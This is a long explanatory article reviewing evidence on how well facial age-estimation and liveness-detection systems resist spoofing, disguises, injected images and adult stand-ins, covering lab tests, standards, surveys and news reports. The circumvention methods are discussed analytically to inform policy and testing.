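In a 2023 NIST test, Ngan, Grother and Hom ran 82 passive liveness detection algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. The attacks fell into nine categories. In the impersonation tests, they set each algorithm's threshold to reject 1% of genuine images and counted the attacks it missed. Four algorithms missed none of the 1,417 photographs of prints and screens, which puts their true miss rate for this kind of image below about 0.2%. The best algorithm also missed none of 207 flexible silicone masks. For two other types of attack, which NIST has not publicly described, the best algorithms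 missed 7% and 13%.

Ngan and colleagues found that only a small share of the 82 algorithms were notably good at detection. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate ones gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, which suggests that different developers' software makes different mistakes. NIST ran the algorithms on stored pictures, so the test did not cover prompts, depth sensors, coloured light or injected images. The algorithms are now almost four years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

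The US Department of Homeland Security has since run tests with live volunteers. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a test of 21 systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. The department considered the systems broadly representative of the state of the art. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of the attacks with screens and prints, while the worst missed 88%. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users, while the median active system accepted only 85% of them.

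Passive systems did worse in the department's next test, whose results came out in 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on six active and twelve passive systems. Eight of the passive systems met the test's standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. Of the active systems, two met the standard for genuine users and three met the standard for attacks.

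Paravision's passive system met the standard for attacks, with an APCER of 1.7%, a BPCER below 0.5% and a run time of 2.3 seconds. Idemia's active system had an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%, and took 23 seconds. Paravision's chief product officer, Joey Pritikin, told Biometric Update that passive detection is no longer the weaker option. His product's result supports him, but the other eleven passive systems all missed the standard for attacks, which half of the active ones met. Perhaps their vendors had chosen lenient thresholds, and stricter ones would have stopped more attacks. The published rates cover only one setting per system, so they can't show whether the thresholds or the detectors caused the failures.

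Genuine users are also rejected more often outside good laboratory conditions. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) had 634 volunteers photograph themselves on three phone models, then ran the pictures, which included no attacks, through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users, and the researchers counted a system as successful if it rejected less than 3% on every phone.

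In office lighting, with a staff member guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems succeeded. When an app took the picture automatically, as in a typical online check, four did, and in very dim light only one did. One system rejected nobody in office light but rejected 66% of users in dim light on one of the phones. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor. The light in a teenager's bedroom at night is closer to the dim test than to the office one, so a website should expect more rejections than a vendor's test figures imply. Howard and colleagues warn that customers may respond by loosening the threshold, which would let more attacks through in good light as well as bad.

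Prompts may help against newer forms of attack. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested an interactive system against software that swaps another face into live video. When users held still at the start of a session, the detector rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session 88% of the time. During the prompted movements, this rose to 99%. The complete system missed two of 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). The true APCER could be as high as 8.5% at 95% confidence, and the sample is too small to show how well such a system would do in use.

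Laboratories that test a whole identity system, including the match with the photo on a document, also measure the impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR), the share of attacks that succeed from start to finish. An ordinary age check has no such match, so the equivalent would be the share of attacks that pass liveness detection and also receive an age above the challenge age. Almost any picture of a middle-aged adult would meet the second condition.

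### Why injected images need separate tests

An injected image enters the system between image capture and processing, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. A product can therefore pass every presentation test even if no one has tested its defences against injection.

Testing those defences also takes different skills, because the laboratory has to attack the app and the device as a hacker would. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that the international standards bodies formed a joint group of biometrics and information security experts for this reason. Injection may also be the more serious threat. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider it far easier to repeat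 on a large scale, since presentation attacks generally take manual work each time.

The main specification for detecting injection attacks is CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), which the European standards committee CEN published in November 2024. In July 2026 it was still the only such specification in operation, according to Biometric Update. It is sometimes listed with a later year. The Swedish catalogue entry, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), dates it to 2026, which may only be the year Sweden adopted it. The specification requires tests with genuine users, so a product can't pass by rejecting everyone. It leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107, so a provider needs testing under both documents to cover both kinds of attack.

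The planned international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, uses the European text as its starting point. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, gives 2027 as the planned publication year. ISO/IEC has opened a separate project on how to test deepfake detection in biometric systems.

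iBeta began testing against the European specification in June 2026. Testers give each attack a weight that depends on factors such as the time and expertise it requires, and the total determines the level, with "Substantial" below "High". David Yambay of iBeta explains in the sponsored article that an attack's weight can fall as technology makes it easier. He also says that any part of the product may stop the attack, whether or not the vendor built that part to detect injection. This is a sensible way to test a complete product, but it means that the result may not carry over if a customer takes only the liveness component and builds its own app around it.

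European law is creating demand for these tests. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified trust service providers have until the end of 2026 to meet testing rules covering both presentation and injection attacks. These providers are companies officially approved to provide services such as legally recognised electronic signatures. The deadline does not apply to a company just because it checks ages.

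SecurityBrief's *iProov tech earns top rating for injection attack defence* (February 2026) reports that iProov's product was the first to pass the Level 4 evaluation by the laboratory Ingenium and meet the European specification at "High". Burt's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (2026) reports that Idemia's product blocked every attack. As with other clean results, no failures in 30 attempts would still allow a true failure rate of almost 10%.

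A certificate also covers a particular product on a particular platform. Persona (2026), an identity company, announced in November that its software kit for Android phones had reached "High". This is good evidence about Android apps that use the tested version of the kit, but no evidence about age checks in a desktop browser, where Rescorla and colleagues found it much harder to trust the device.

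## What happens when the camera is shown a picture or video of an adult?

In an ordinary age check, only liveness detection can stop a 14-year-old who holds up a photo of a 45-year-old woman. Rescorla and colleagues note that researchers have studied attacks on age estimation less than attacks on remote identity checks. The main public evidence is one laboratory experiment, one test of working services and a series of news reports. Journalists checked some of the reported cases themselves, while others rely on a child's account.

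### Age estimates barely change on replayed faces

Korshunov and colleagues at the Swiss research institute Idiap studied this question in 2024 and knew of no earlier scientific study of it. They took 3,504 photographs of people aged from a few months to 116 years from a public collection of faces with known ages. They showed the pictures on a screen, recorded the screen with three phone models and kept one frame for each picture. They could then compare an age estimator's results on the originals and the replayed copies.

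The team sorted ages into seven bands, with boundaries at 8, 13, 18, 25, 35 and 50, and tried four ways of training an estimator. The first was plain classification. The second, "regression via classification", divides the ages into classes in several overlapping ways and averages the answers into a single age. The other two train the network to match a spread of probabilities. The width of that spread is fixed in one method and depends on the person's age in the other.

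To score the results, they used F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of faces placed in a band that belong there, and recall (R) is the share of faces belonging in a band that the software places there:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect estimator scores 1. The table shows the four methods after training on the same combined set of images.

| Training method | F1 on original images | F1 on replayed images, lowest to highest of three phones |
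|---|---|---|
| Plain classification | 0.567 | 0.510 to 0.536 |
| Regression via classification | 0.596 | 0.571 to 0.583 |
| Fixed spread | 0.589 | 0.574 to 0.597 |
| Spread that depends on age | 0.591 | 0.584 to 0.595 |

The team also trained versions on a smaller set of images and one with a different network, for eight models in all. They scored between 0.567 and 0.599 on the original images and between 0.510 and 0.597 on the replayed ones. The average drop was only 0.024, and scores were higher on the replayed images in two of the 24 comparisons.

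F1 is not quite the right measure for an age gate, because it counts a 34-year-old placed in the 35-to-50 band as a mistake, even though a website with a limit of 18 would let her in either way. For one model, Korshunov and colleagues also published the share of each age group placed in each band. Adding up the adult bands gives the share that would pass a limit of 18. On one phone's recordings, the model placed about 99% of the replayed faces aged 25 to 35 in a band of 18 or over, and practically all of the older ones. A challenge age of 25 would have made little difference to the middle-aged faces, since the model placed 95% of the replayed 35- to 50-year-olds above it.

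The same figures show that these research models are weak at estimating age. The model placed 80% of the 13- to 18-year-olds in an adult band when shown the original photographs, and 41% of them in a band of 25 or over. The median commercial algorithm in NIST's benchmark put only 7.8% of 17-year-olds at 25 or over. A better estimator might depend more on fine skin texture, which a screen distorts, so it might do worse on replayed faces than these models did.

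The difference is probably small, though. Some of NIST's visa photographs are photographs of prints, and Rescorla and colleagues report that the best algorithms still had a mean absolute error of only 2.7 years on the visa set. Software that can estimate age from a photographed print should also be able to do so from a photographed screen.

The team improved the quality of the pictures before replaying them on a screen, because many of the originals were small. Any difference in scores between the originals and the replayed copies could therefore come from the screen, the retouching, or both.

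### Why the liveness results are hard to read

Korshunov and colleagues then ran two published liveness models, DeepPixBiS and CDCN++, on the same images. Both had learned from a public collection of printed photos and replayed videos that other researchers had made for testing face recognition. The team reported the average of the two liveness error rates:

average error = (APCER + BPCER) / 2

On their home collection, the average error was 2.1% for DeepPixBiS and 7.5% for CDCN++. On the new images, it ranged from 38.9% to 61.2%, depending on the model and the phone. A detector that accepts everything has an average error of 50%, because it misses all the attacks and rejects no genuine images, and tossing a coin gives the same average. Two other threshold settings didn't help, with averages between 34.8% and 63.3%.

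The average error rate doesn't show how many replayed faces the model accepted, because it combines missed attacks with rejected genuine images. An average of 38.9% means that the two rates add up to 77.8%, so the model could have missed anywhere from none to about 78% of the attacks, with rejected genuine images making up the rest. The worst result, an average of 61.2%, does set a minimum. The two rates then add up to 122.4%, and since neither can exceed 100%, each must be at least 22.4%. On that phone's recordings, CDCN++ therefore accepted more than a fifth of the attacks, and possibly far more.

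The "genuine" images make the other half of the average doubtful. They were photographs collected from the web, many of them small, whereas the liveness models had been trained on phone recordings of live people. A model could easily reject a web photograph, and arguably that would be correct, because nobody was in front of the camera. Since the experiment included no live people, its rejection rates are weak evidence of how often a real age check would turn away honest users.

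Still frames also lack most of what a modern liveness system uses, such as movement and responses to prompts. The models had no information about the device either, so they could use only the texture of the image.

The sharp drop between the home collection and the new one does carry over. A detector that makes few errors on familiar images can fail on unfamiliar ones, so a provider that takes its liveness software from identity checks should test it again on the faces and cameras of an age check. Korshunov and colleagues conclude that age checks need their own attack detection. They released their recordings for that purpose, and Idiap's *UTKPAD* describes file lists for training and testing detectors on them.

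### A test of working services

Commercial providers can use more than a single frame, but they don't always stop a picture either. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) tested the age checks on European adult websites. Of ten providers offering facial age estimation, five accepted some material shown on a screen. The team also tried injecting images, and none of the ten providers resisted everything it tried.

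These are counts of providers that failed at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. If a provider stops nine attacks in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a dozen attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. That provider would probably be counted as a failure, just like one that accepts every picture.

For a website, though, the count may be more relevant, because a teenager who fails can usually try again and needs to succeed only once. The provider could limit the number of attempts, but Rescorla and colleagues point out that it would then have to keep records of people who failed, and those people are more likely to be children.

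The count also gives every provider equal weight, but two of them dominate the British and French markets, so five of the ten providers don't necessarily account for half of all age checks.

*Part D* of the Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial is more reassuring. It reports that most of the age estimation systems had presentation attack detection in line with ISO/IEC 30107. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a system whose detector follows the standard can still miss some attacks.

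### Game characters on Discord and Reddit

The best-documented public failures date from July 2025, when Britain's age-check rules for pornography took effect. A user of the social network X posted that they had passed Discord's face check by showing the camera a video game character on a screen. The character was a detailed likeness of an adult actor.

Journalists at two outlets, who had no part in the original claim, repeated the test. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* reports that a staff member passed Discord's check in about thirty seconds. Gizmodo's *‘Death Stranding’ Is Helping UK Users Bypass Age Verification Laws* reports that Tom Warren of The Verge passed Discord's check and then Reddit's. His attempt failed on Bluesky, which used a different provider.

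The journalists tested whether the check could fail, but they didn't report how many attempts were unsuccessful, so their reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They tested the versions running in July 2025, which the providers may have changed since. Discord and Reddit had not replied to Gizmodo when it published.

Biometric Update's *Increasing adoption forces facial age estimation to retread familiar debates* objects that liveness detection can generally prevent such attacks, and that critics of the technology leave this out. Laboratory results for the better products support the first point. But Discord's check had a form of liveness detection, a request for a facial movement, and a moving picture still got past it. PC Gamer thought the request would probably stop a still picture, such as a character on a magazine cover.

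A prompt is useful only if the software can also tell that the face responding to it is real. The character's face was artificial and shown on a screen, and a good detector could have rejected it for either reason. Rescorla and colleagues call the attack unsophisticated and think it should raise concern about how well providers have designed these systems to resist circumvention. That is a fair reading of the Discord and Reddit results, but two services are too few to judge the whole industry.

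### The Snapchat photo

The evidence is much weaker for the most widely discussed case of someone using a plain photograph. In late 2025, shortly before Australia's social media restrictions for under-16s took effect, a 13-year-old Australian told the BBC that she had passed Snapchat's age check with a photo of her mother. She said she had also heard of someone using a picture of Beyoncé.

Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* reports that the BBC did not give details of the incident to Snapchat's owner, Snap, or to Snap's supplier, k-ID, before publication. Once k-ID had the details, it called the girl's account "extremely improbable", because its liveness detection can spot still images. The BBC added the reply to its article but has not said whether it confirmed her claim.

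Two other executives supported k-ID. Deepak Tewari, who runs k-ID's age estimation supplier, Privately, told Biometric Update that the company uses both active and passive liveness checks, so a photo would be very unlikely to pass. Robin Tombs of Yoti, a competitor, pointed out that liveness testing starts with photographs, and that a product has to stop all of them to pass iBeta's Level 1.

These replies make the claim less likely, but they describe what the product should do, and none includes a record of her session. A laboratory test with no failures also doesn't rule out a small failure rate.

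k-ID could be right that any particular attempt is extremely unlikely to work, and the girl could still be telling the truth, because a few attempts can succeed when many children try. Suppose the check wrongly accepts one photo in 500, and 1,000 children each try once. On average two get in, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The children who fail have little to tell a reporter. The girl could also be mistaken, or have left out something that mattered.

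The provider's records might have settled the question, but quick deletion of images is one of the main privacy promises that providers of facial age estimation make. In the Discord case, PC Gamer noted that k-ID says it does not permanently store video selfies, so it could not discover later that it had accepted a game character. If k-ID handled the Snapchat images the same way, neither side could prove its case afterwards. A provider could keep the liveness score without the picture, which would at least show how close the decision had been.

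Biometric Update also mentions a Guardian report of a 15-year-old who passed an age estimation check on Snapchat. He could have passed without a picture of an adult, because he had to look only a year older than he is to pass for 16, and errors of that size are common. Mediaweek's *Snapchat touts safety as under-16 age-check loopholes emerge* (2026) cites a later report in The Sydney Morning Herald that children were easily getting past Snapchat's check. That report is further evidence that the check lets some children through, but it adds no support for the claim about the mother's photo.

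### Later claims and the suppliers' replies

404 Media's *Kids Say They're Using Photos of Trump and Markiplier* reports similar claims from children about Gorilla Tag, a virtual reality game with a young audience. They said that pictures of famous people passed the game's k-ID check. Because these claims come from the children themselves, they deserve about as much weight as the Snapchat story. The two accounts are similar and both involve k-ID, which makes each somewhat more plausible, but children also repeat stories they have heard online.

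Roblox, a gaming platform, made age checks compulsory for chat in January 2026. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* describes online videos in which the check classified users as adults after they showed it images of avatars or, in one case, a photo of the singer Kurt Cobain. Video is better evidence than an anecdote because viewers can see the result. But the person posting it can choose which attempt to show and edit the recording, and Engadget did not repeat the tests.

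Roblox's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, replied that tens of millions of users had already completed the process and that nobody should expect it to be flawless overnight. With that many users, a handful of videos is not evidence of a high failure rate, but even a low rate would let many people through. If 20 million people took the check, 1% of them showed it a picture, and the check failed to detect one picture in 200, then 1,000 people would get through.

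The company told the Daily Dot that it uses liveness signals and fraud checks to detect manipulated appearances, though the question was about make-up and filters rather than photographs. It has also begun testing repeat checks for users whose behaviour doesn't fit their declared age, which could catch some who passed with a picture.

Before the Roblox check became compulsory, an expert interviewed in Syracuse University's *The Spoofing Problem* (2025) said that all camera-based methods are open to spoofing and that an ordinary laptop or desktop camera probably lacks the hardware for sophisticated liveness tests. Despite this limitation, systems vary in strength. Some passive products in the American government's tests used ordinary images and still stopped every screen and print, while some services have had no liveness detection at all, which contributed to a British fine for AVS Group.

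In a 2026 letter to Ofcom, Roblox wrote that independent laboratories had tested and certified the technology of its supplier, Persona. It cited a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18. That is a good result for children who show their own faces, but even a perfectly accurate estimator would have classified the Cobain photo as an adult. The relevant figure would be the APCER for photographs and screens, measured on the version Roblox deploys and at the threshold it has chosen.

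## What if a live adult stands in, or a child looks older?

Good liveness detection would have rejected the photo of Kurt Cobain on Roblox, but it would have correctly accepted a player's father in front of the same camera, because he is alive and present. It would also be correct to accept a 12-year-old who has drawn on a moustache. At the age estimation workshop that Biometric Update covered, Chris Allgrove described a user in ageing make-up as both a spoof attack and a live face, and he expected liveness algorithms to fail in such cases.

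Stand-ins and make-up need different remedies. The age estimate for a stand-in may be accurate but applies to the wrong person, whereas make-up leads to a wrong estimate for the right person.

### How often does an adult take the check?

Ofcom lists help from adults among the ways children may get round a check. A parent or older sibling might complete the check for them, or lend an ID document or credit card details. But the regulator concluded in July 2026 that it had no reliable evidence, from large enough samples, of how common circumvention is.

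The figure that comes up most often is that 17% of surveyed parents had actively helped their child get past an age check. Another 9% had allowed it or knowingly ignored it. Parents said they did this only when they believed the activity was safe. The figures come from *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, which surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents between 15 September and 1 October 2025.

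The share of parents who stood in at a camera is probably well below 17%, because parents may also have counted other kinds of help, such as typing an earlier birth year into a sign-up form. That uncertainty is bigger than the sampling error, which is only about two percentage points either way with a sample of that size. The survey also took place only two months after Britain's new rules took effect, and Internet Matters acknowledges that some people may have been thinking of an earlier period.

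The children's answers give more detail about methods. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a second survey, commissioned by the British government, covered 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these, 24% had pretended to be someone older, and the survey reports several methods as shares of that group. The table converts these to approximate shares of all children surveyed. A dash means the headline results have no separate figure.

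| Way round the check | Internet Matters, ages 9 to 16 | BMG Research, ages 11 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 32% | 39% |
| False date of birth | 13% | 11% |
| Someone else's login | 9% | – |
| Someone else's device | 8% | – |
| A parent's or relative's ID | – | 3% |
| Another person's ID | – | 1% |
| Altered images or a disguise | – | 1% |
| VPN or similar tool | 7% | 10% |

A VPN (virtual private network) can make a device appear to be in another country, where the service may not require a check. The device and VPN figures for the first survey come from *Response to Internet Matters report* by AVPA, the trade association for age-check companies. Ofcom treats the same 7% as a share of the children who had got round a check, which would make it about 2% of all children. AVPA's reading, 7% of all children, seems more likely because the other figures in the list are shares of all children.

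The table has no separate row for using a live adult's face. The most common single method was giving a false birth date, which works only on services that rely on the age users declare. When a child uses a borrowed login or device, an adult has usually passed the check earlier. In BMG Research's sample, only 26% of children had ever come across facial age estimation, so most had never had a reason to ask an adult to take such a check for them. Of the children who had got round an age check of any kind, 10% had learned how from a parent or guardian.

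Ofcom asked 13- to 17-year-olds a narrower question, about getting around checks that involve, for example, giving credit card details, sharing a photo ID or scanning your face. In that study, 16% said they knew how and 5% said they had done it in the past 12 months. The question excludes typed birth dates, which probably explains much of the gap between Ofcom's 5% and BMG Research's 39%. But it combines three kinds of check, and the answers don't show whether a child used an adult's face, a borrowed card or something else.

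Ofcom warns that children may not admit to getting around age checks. A girl whose mother took the check for her may also fail to report it because she may not think of it as getting around the check. If her mother did it by mistake, neither of them has any wrongdoing to admit.

### Parents on Roblox

The clearest evidence that parents take face checks for their children comes from Roblox. According to MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism*, the company warned in its forum for game creators that some children had ended up in the adult category because their parents had provided an age check for them. In the BBC's *Roblox defends expanded age‑checks after parents raise concerns over errors*, Roblox safety chief Matt Kaufman suggested that many complaints arise when parents complete the check for a child or misunderstand the process.

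Roblox has an obvious motive to blame parents rather than its software, and it is unclear how many of the complaints parents' actions explain. But Roblox admitted in the forum notice that the check had passed adults in place of children, which a company would not say to look good.

A parent who stands in for a child can get the opposite of what they wanted. Roblox told Ofcom that it uses the result of the age check to decide who may chat with whom. A ten-year-old belongs in the band for ages 9 to 12. He can chat with under-16s and with "trusted friends", has no voice chat, and cannot exchange direct messages in games unless a parent changes the setting. If his 38-year-old mother looks into the camera instead, he goes into the adult band, where he can use voice chat with anyone aged 16 or over but can no longer chat with children his own age unless they are trusted friends.

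His mother may have thought she was giving him permission to chat. Parents who help only when they believe an activity is safe can't properly judge its safety unless they know what the result will unlock.

AVPA compares collusion to an adult buying age-restricted products for a minor, and argues that it calls for stronger social norms and better guidance for parents. The association says that no system can entirely prevent collusion, so it is not evidence that the technology is flawed. This is reasonable for deliberate help, but it doesn't fit a parent who misread the instructions. The comparison also understates the effect, because an adult who passes a check for a teenager may give them months of access to an account rather than a single product.

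British law requires pornography services to establish whether "a particular user" is a child, and a stand-in prevents that even if a parent approves. There is a case for leaving the decision to parents, who know their own children, but an older brother or a friend from school can stand in just as easily and has less reason to consider what is suitable.

### What a service can do about stand-ins

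Mistakes should be the easiest to fix. A service can tell parents plainly that the child must be in front of the camera, and offer a way to correct the result. Roblox lets parents correct a child's age once, through its parental controls. This works only if the parent notices the error and gives the true age, so it does little about parents who meant to get the wrong result.

Matching the face to a document doesn't stop an adult from standing in, because they can use their own card. It puts the adult's name on record with the provider, which might deter a stranger or an older friend, but probably not a mother. It would also require many young users to provide identity documents. Most of the social media services that told Ofcom they infer age from behaviour had decided against documents as their main method for this reason.

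Behaviour on the account gives evidence that the check can't, because it comes from the person who actually uses the service. Roblox gives the example of a user whose face check put them in a younger child's band but who plays like a teenager or an adult. That user may have to take another check. In principle, the same comparison could identify a ten-year-old in the adult band.

The main objection to inferring age from activity is that a child has to use the service before the model has anything to analyse. Ofcom rejected the method for pornography sites for this reason. Many such sites would also have little activity to analyse, since 52% of active users of online pornography in one Ofcom survey said they always use private browsing. Shared devices are another problem, because if a boy and his father play on the same account, the model analyses a mixture of their behaviour and could be wrong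 about both.

Behavioural monitoring is also intrusive, because it profiles every user to find a few children. According to Ofcom, Britain's data protection regulator accepts it as a way to find under-13s who have got past a robust age gate, provided the service can show that its model works and that its use is necessary and proportionate. The data regulator does not accept it as a way to make up for a weak gate.

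Ofcom also suggests that services consider repeating the check after a trigger such as suspicious behaviour or a new log-in. This would catch a child whose adult helper was available only once. It would be much less effective if the helper were a parent in the next room, and each repeat would add to the risk of wrongly turning away a young adult.

Notifying parents is cheaper, and in BMG Research's survey, 39% of the children who had got round a check chose it as something that would deter them. It is useless if the parent took the check on the child's behalf. Of these measures, behavioural signals followed by a new check seem the most promising for services with accounts, because they don't depend on the helper's honesty. None of the measures helps much on websites that people visit without an account.

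### When a child's own face looks older

The best-known report of a child changing his appearance is a mother's account that Euronews (2026) repeated. She said that her 12-year-old son drew on a moustache and a platform's face check then put his age at 15. The account comes from focus groups that Internet Matters held with 23 children and 21 parents in February 2026. It is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often this works.

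It doesn't even show that the moustache made the difference, because by the earlier calculation for a limit of 13, about one in ten 12-year-olds would get an estimate of 15 or more without a disguise. Measuring a disguise's effect requires comparing estimates for the same child with and without it.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, made this comparison with edited photographs. They used software to add one of four simple forms of drawn-on facial hair or cosmetics to pictures of children. The edit was the only difference between the original and edited pictures, so it must have caused any change in the estimate.

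The team set the threshold at 13, the minimum age on services such as Instagram and Facebook, with no buffer. The pictures came from three public collections. The children were aged 6 to 12 in one and 3 to 9 in another. The third records ages only in bands, and the team used the bands 4 to 6 and 8 to 13, so a few of its "underage" children may have been 13 and therefore old enough.

All seven models were openly available. Three were image models built to estimate age, two were trained on images paired with text and then adapted to age groups, and two were general-purpose AI models that answer questions about pictures. The team asked the general-purpose models how old the person looked and told them to reply with a single number.

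The main measure was the flip rate:

flip rate = children judged under 13 before the edit but 13 or over after it / all children judged under 13 before the edit

On the first collection, the weakest model correctly judged about 804 of every 1,000 children to be under 13. The most damaging edit reversed 61% of those decisions, or about 490, leaving fewer than a third of the children correctly classified.

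| Most damaging edit | Ages 6 to 12 | Bands 4 to 6 and 8 to 13 | Ages 3 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 61.0% | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| Most robust model | 7.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Across all models and collections, this edit flipped 20.8% of correct decisions and raised the estimated age by 2.9 years on average. The other three edits flipped between 2.5% and 9.9%. Without the weakest model, the 20.8% falls to about 15%. Its developers designed that model to use the body as well as the face, and here it had only faces, so the comparison may be a little unfair.

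LLaVA-1.6, one of the general-purpose models, was the most robust. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that its training data or architecture may be the reason, but they did not establish the cause. LLaVA-1.6 also had the lowest average error on unedited pictures, at 3.2 years. However, a buyer can't infer resistance to make-up from an accuracy benchmark, because another model had an average error of 3.3 years and a flip rate as high as 37%.

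### What a wider buffer would do

A threshold of 13 with no buffer is a hard test because a small increase in estimated age puts many children over it. The models let through 12% of the children on average before any editing, and 29% after the most damaging edit.

The same increase would matter less with a wide buffer. In the earlier worked example, errors are unbiased and normally distributed, with a mean absolute error of 3 years. If a disguise adds 2.9 years to every estimate, the share of 12-year-olds who pass rises from 39% to 69% with a pass mark of 13. With a challenge age of 25, the share of 16-year-olds who pass rises sixfold, from 0.8% to about 5%, but about 19 in 20 still fail.

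This calculation assumes that a disguise adds as much to a teenager's estimated age as to a younger child's, which the study did not test. If that is true, disguises are mainly a problem for services with age limits of 13 or 16, where a wide buffer isn't practical.

### Differences between groups

The effect of the edits also varied with sex and ethnicity. In the collection with children aged 3 to 9, the most damaging edit flipped 19.2% of correct decisions for girls and 17.9% for boys, averaged across the models. The other three edits also flipped a larger share for girls, in one case twice as large (4.8% compared with 2.4%).

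By ethnicity, the rates for the most damaging edit were:

| Group | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Indian | 24.0% |
| Black | 23.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.2% |
| Latino | 17.9% |
| White | 17.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.2% |
| East Asian | 13.9% |

The order of the groups varied by edit, but East Asian children were always the least affected. The group figures have no margins of error, so small gaps, such as the one between 19.2% and 17.9%, may be chance, though the gap between 24.0% and 13.9% is less likely to be. These rates measure how much a disguise changes the decision, not how accurately the software judges each group without one. All the children were under ten, and the pattern could differ among 11- and 12-year-olds, who are more likely to try to get past an age limit of 13.

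### Training the software on altered faces

Developers may be able to remove much of this weakness with little extra work. Sarridis and colleagues left the seven models unchanged and trained a small new classifier on the features each model extracts from a face. They added edited pictures to the training set, equal in number to 1%, 5% or 10% of the underage examples.

When edited pictures made up 1% of the training data, the classifier built on the weakest model correctly rejected 59.2% of children under the edit that affected it most, using ordinary training. A training method that groups similar pictures and gives some groups more weight raised this to 93.0% and brought all seven models to between 89% and 96%. With ordinary training, raising the share of edited pictures to 10% increased the weakest model's rate to 81.4%.

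These gains are large and took little work, but Sarridis and colleagues tested the new classifiers only on underage children, so a classifier that rejected everybody would have scored 100%. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from rejecting more genuine 13-year-olds. The classifiers had also trained on the same four kinds of edit used in the test, so they would probably do worse on an unfamiliar disguise.

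### From edited pictures to real cameras

The study used edited photographs, and nobody wore make-up. A digitally added moustache doesn't smudge, catch the light or look odd when the child turns sideways, so a physical one might be less convincing on video. The edits could also understate the effect of a real disguise. When the team used an image generator to make more realistic versions, the flip rate for the most damaging edit rose from 20.8% to 36.3%. But a generator redraws part of the face, so it may have added other signs of age besides the intended one.

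The study also did not test any commercial age-check product or include liveness detection, account history or network data. Sarridis and colleagues leave open whether the errors would still occur in a complete system. Their flip rates are good evidence that age estimators can rely on superficial cues, but a poor guide to how many children get past any particular service.

AVPA argues that good liveness detection should stop both drawn-on facial hair and cartoon characters, and that a product that let them through would fail certification. This is right about cartoon characters, which aren't live faces, but doubtful about drawn-on facial hair, for the reason Allgrove gave. A certificate for stopping photographs, screens and masks doesn't show that a product can recognise a real child in make-up.

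A developer could train a detector to treat make-up as an attack, but it would then have to distinguish a disguise from ordinary cosmetics. Many adults wear lipstick or have a thin moustache, and a detector that rejected them would turn away genuine users for their normal appearance. Sending flagged users to a second check would be gentler, but a 13-year-old in lipstick might have no other way to prove her age.

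## Does the decision stay with the person who passed?

After a user passes an age check, the service usually stores the result. How easily someone else can use that result depends on its form.

People may borrow logins or devices more often than they try to fool the camera. In the two British surveys, far more children had used someone else's login or device than had altered images or worn a disguise, though the surveys covered different ages and asked different questions. Lavermicocca and colleagues also found that people could often share accounts that had already passed a check.

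### Four ways to store a result

| Form | What ties it to a person | If someone else uses the device or account |
|---|---|---|
| One-session pass | The open browser session | They have access until the session ends |
| Account flag | The login | They have access on any device, for as long as the flag lasts |
| Reusable age token | The browser or app that holds it | They can enter every service that accepts the token |
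| Credential on a device | The phone and its PIN, fingerprint or face check | They have to get past the lock each time |

An account flag is the obvious choice for a service that already has accounts. Roblox's age bands work this way, so a player's band applies to whoever logs in.

After a third party checks a user's age, it can give them a token to present to other services instead of proving their age again. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, describes this process in *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025). One example is AgeAware, from the European project euCONSENT, covered in Biometric Update's *euCONSENT's tokenized age verification set for PoC at upcoming age assurance summit*. A mistake in the original check carries over to every site that accepts the token. If a 14-year-old boy's uncle took the check for him, the boy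 can enter all those sites.

A token can include when and how the check was done. A website could use these details to refuse tokens that are old or come from a method it doesn't trust, though each extra detail makes it easier to single out the user.

How a provider establishes an age is a separate choice from where the result goes. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) therefore assess combinations of the two, across online, device-based and credential-based designs. A face estimate could take any of the four forms in the table.

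The European Union's age verification app stores a credential on the user's device, although it relies on proof of identity rather than a face estimate. According to the European Commission's *Threat Model*, an approved provider verifies the user's age once and sends the app a batch of digitally signed proofs, each stating only that the holder is over 18. The recommended batch is 30 single-use proofs, valid for at most three months. The app asks for a PIN, fingerprint or face check before each use, even if the phone is already unlocked.

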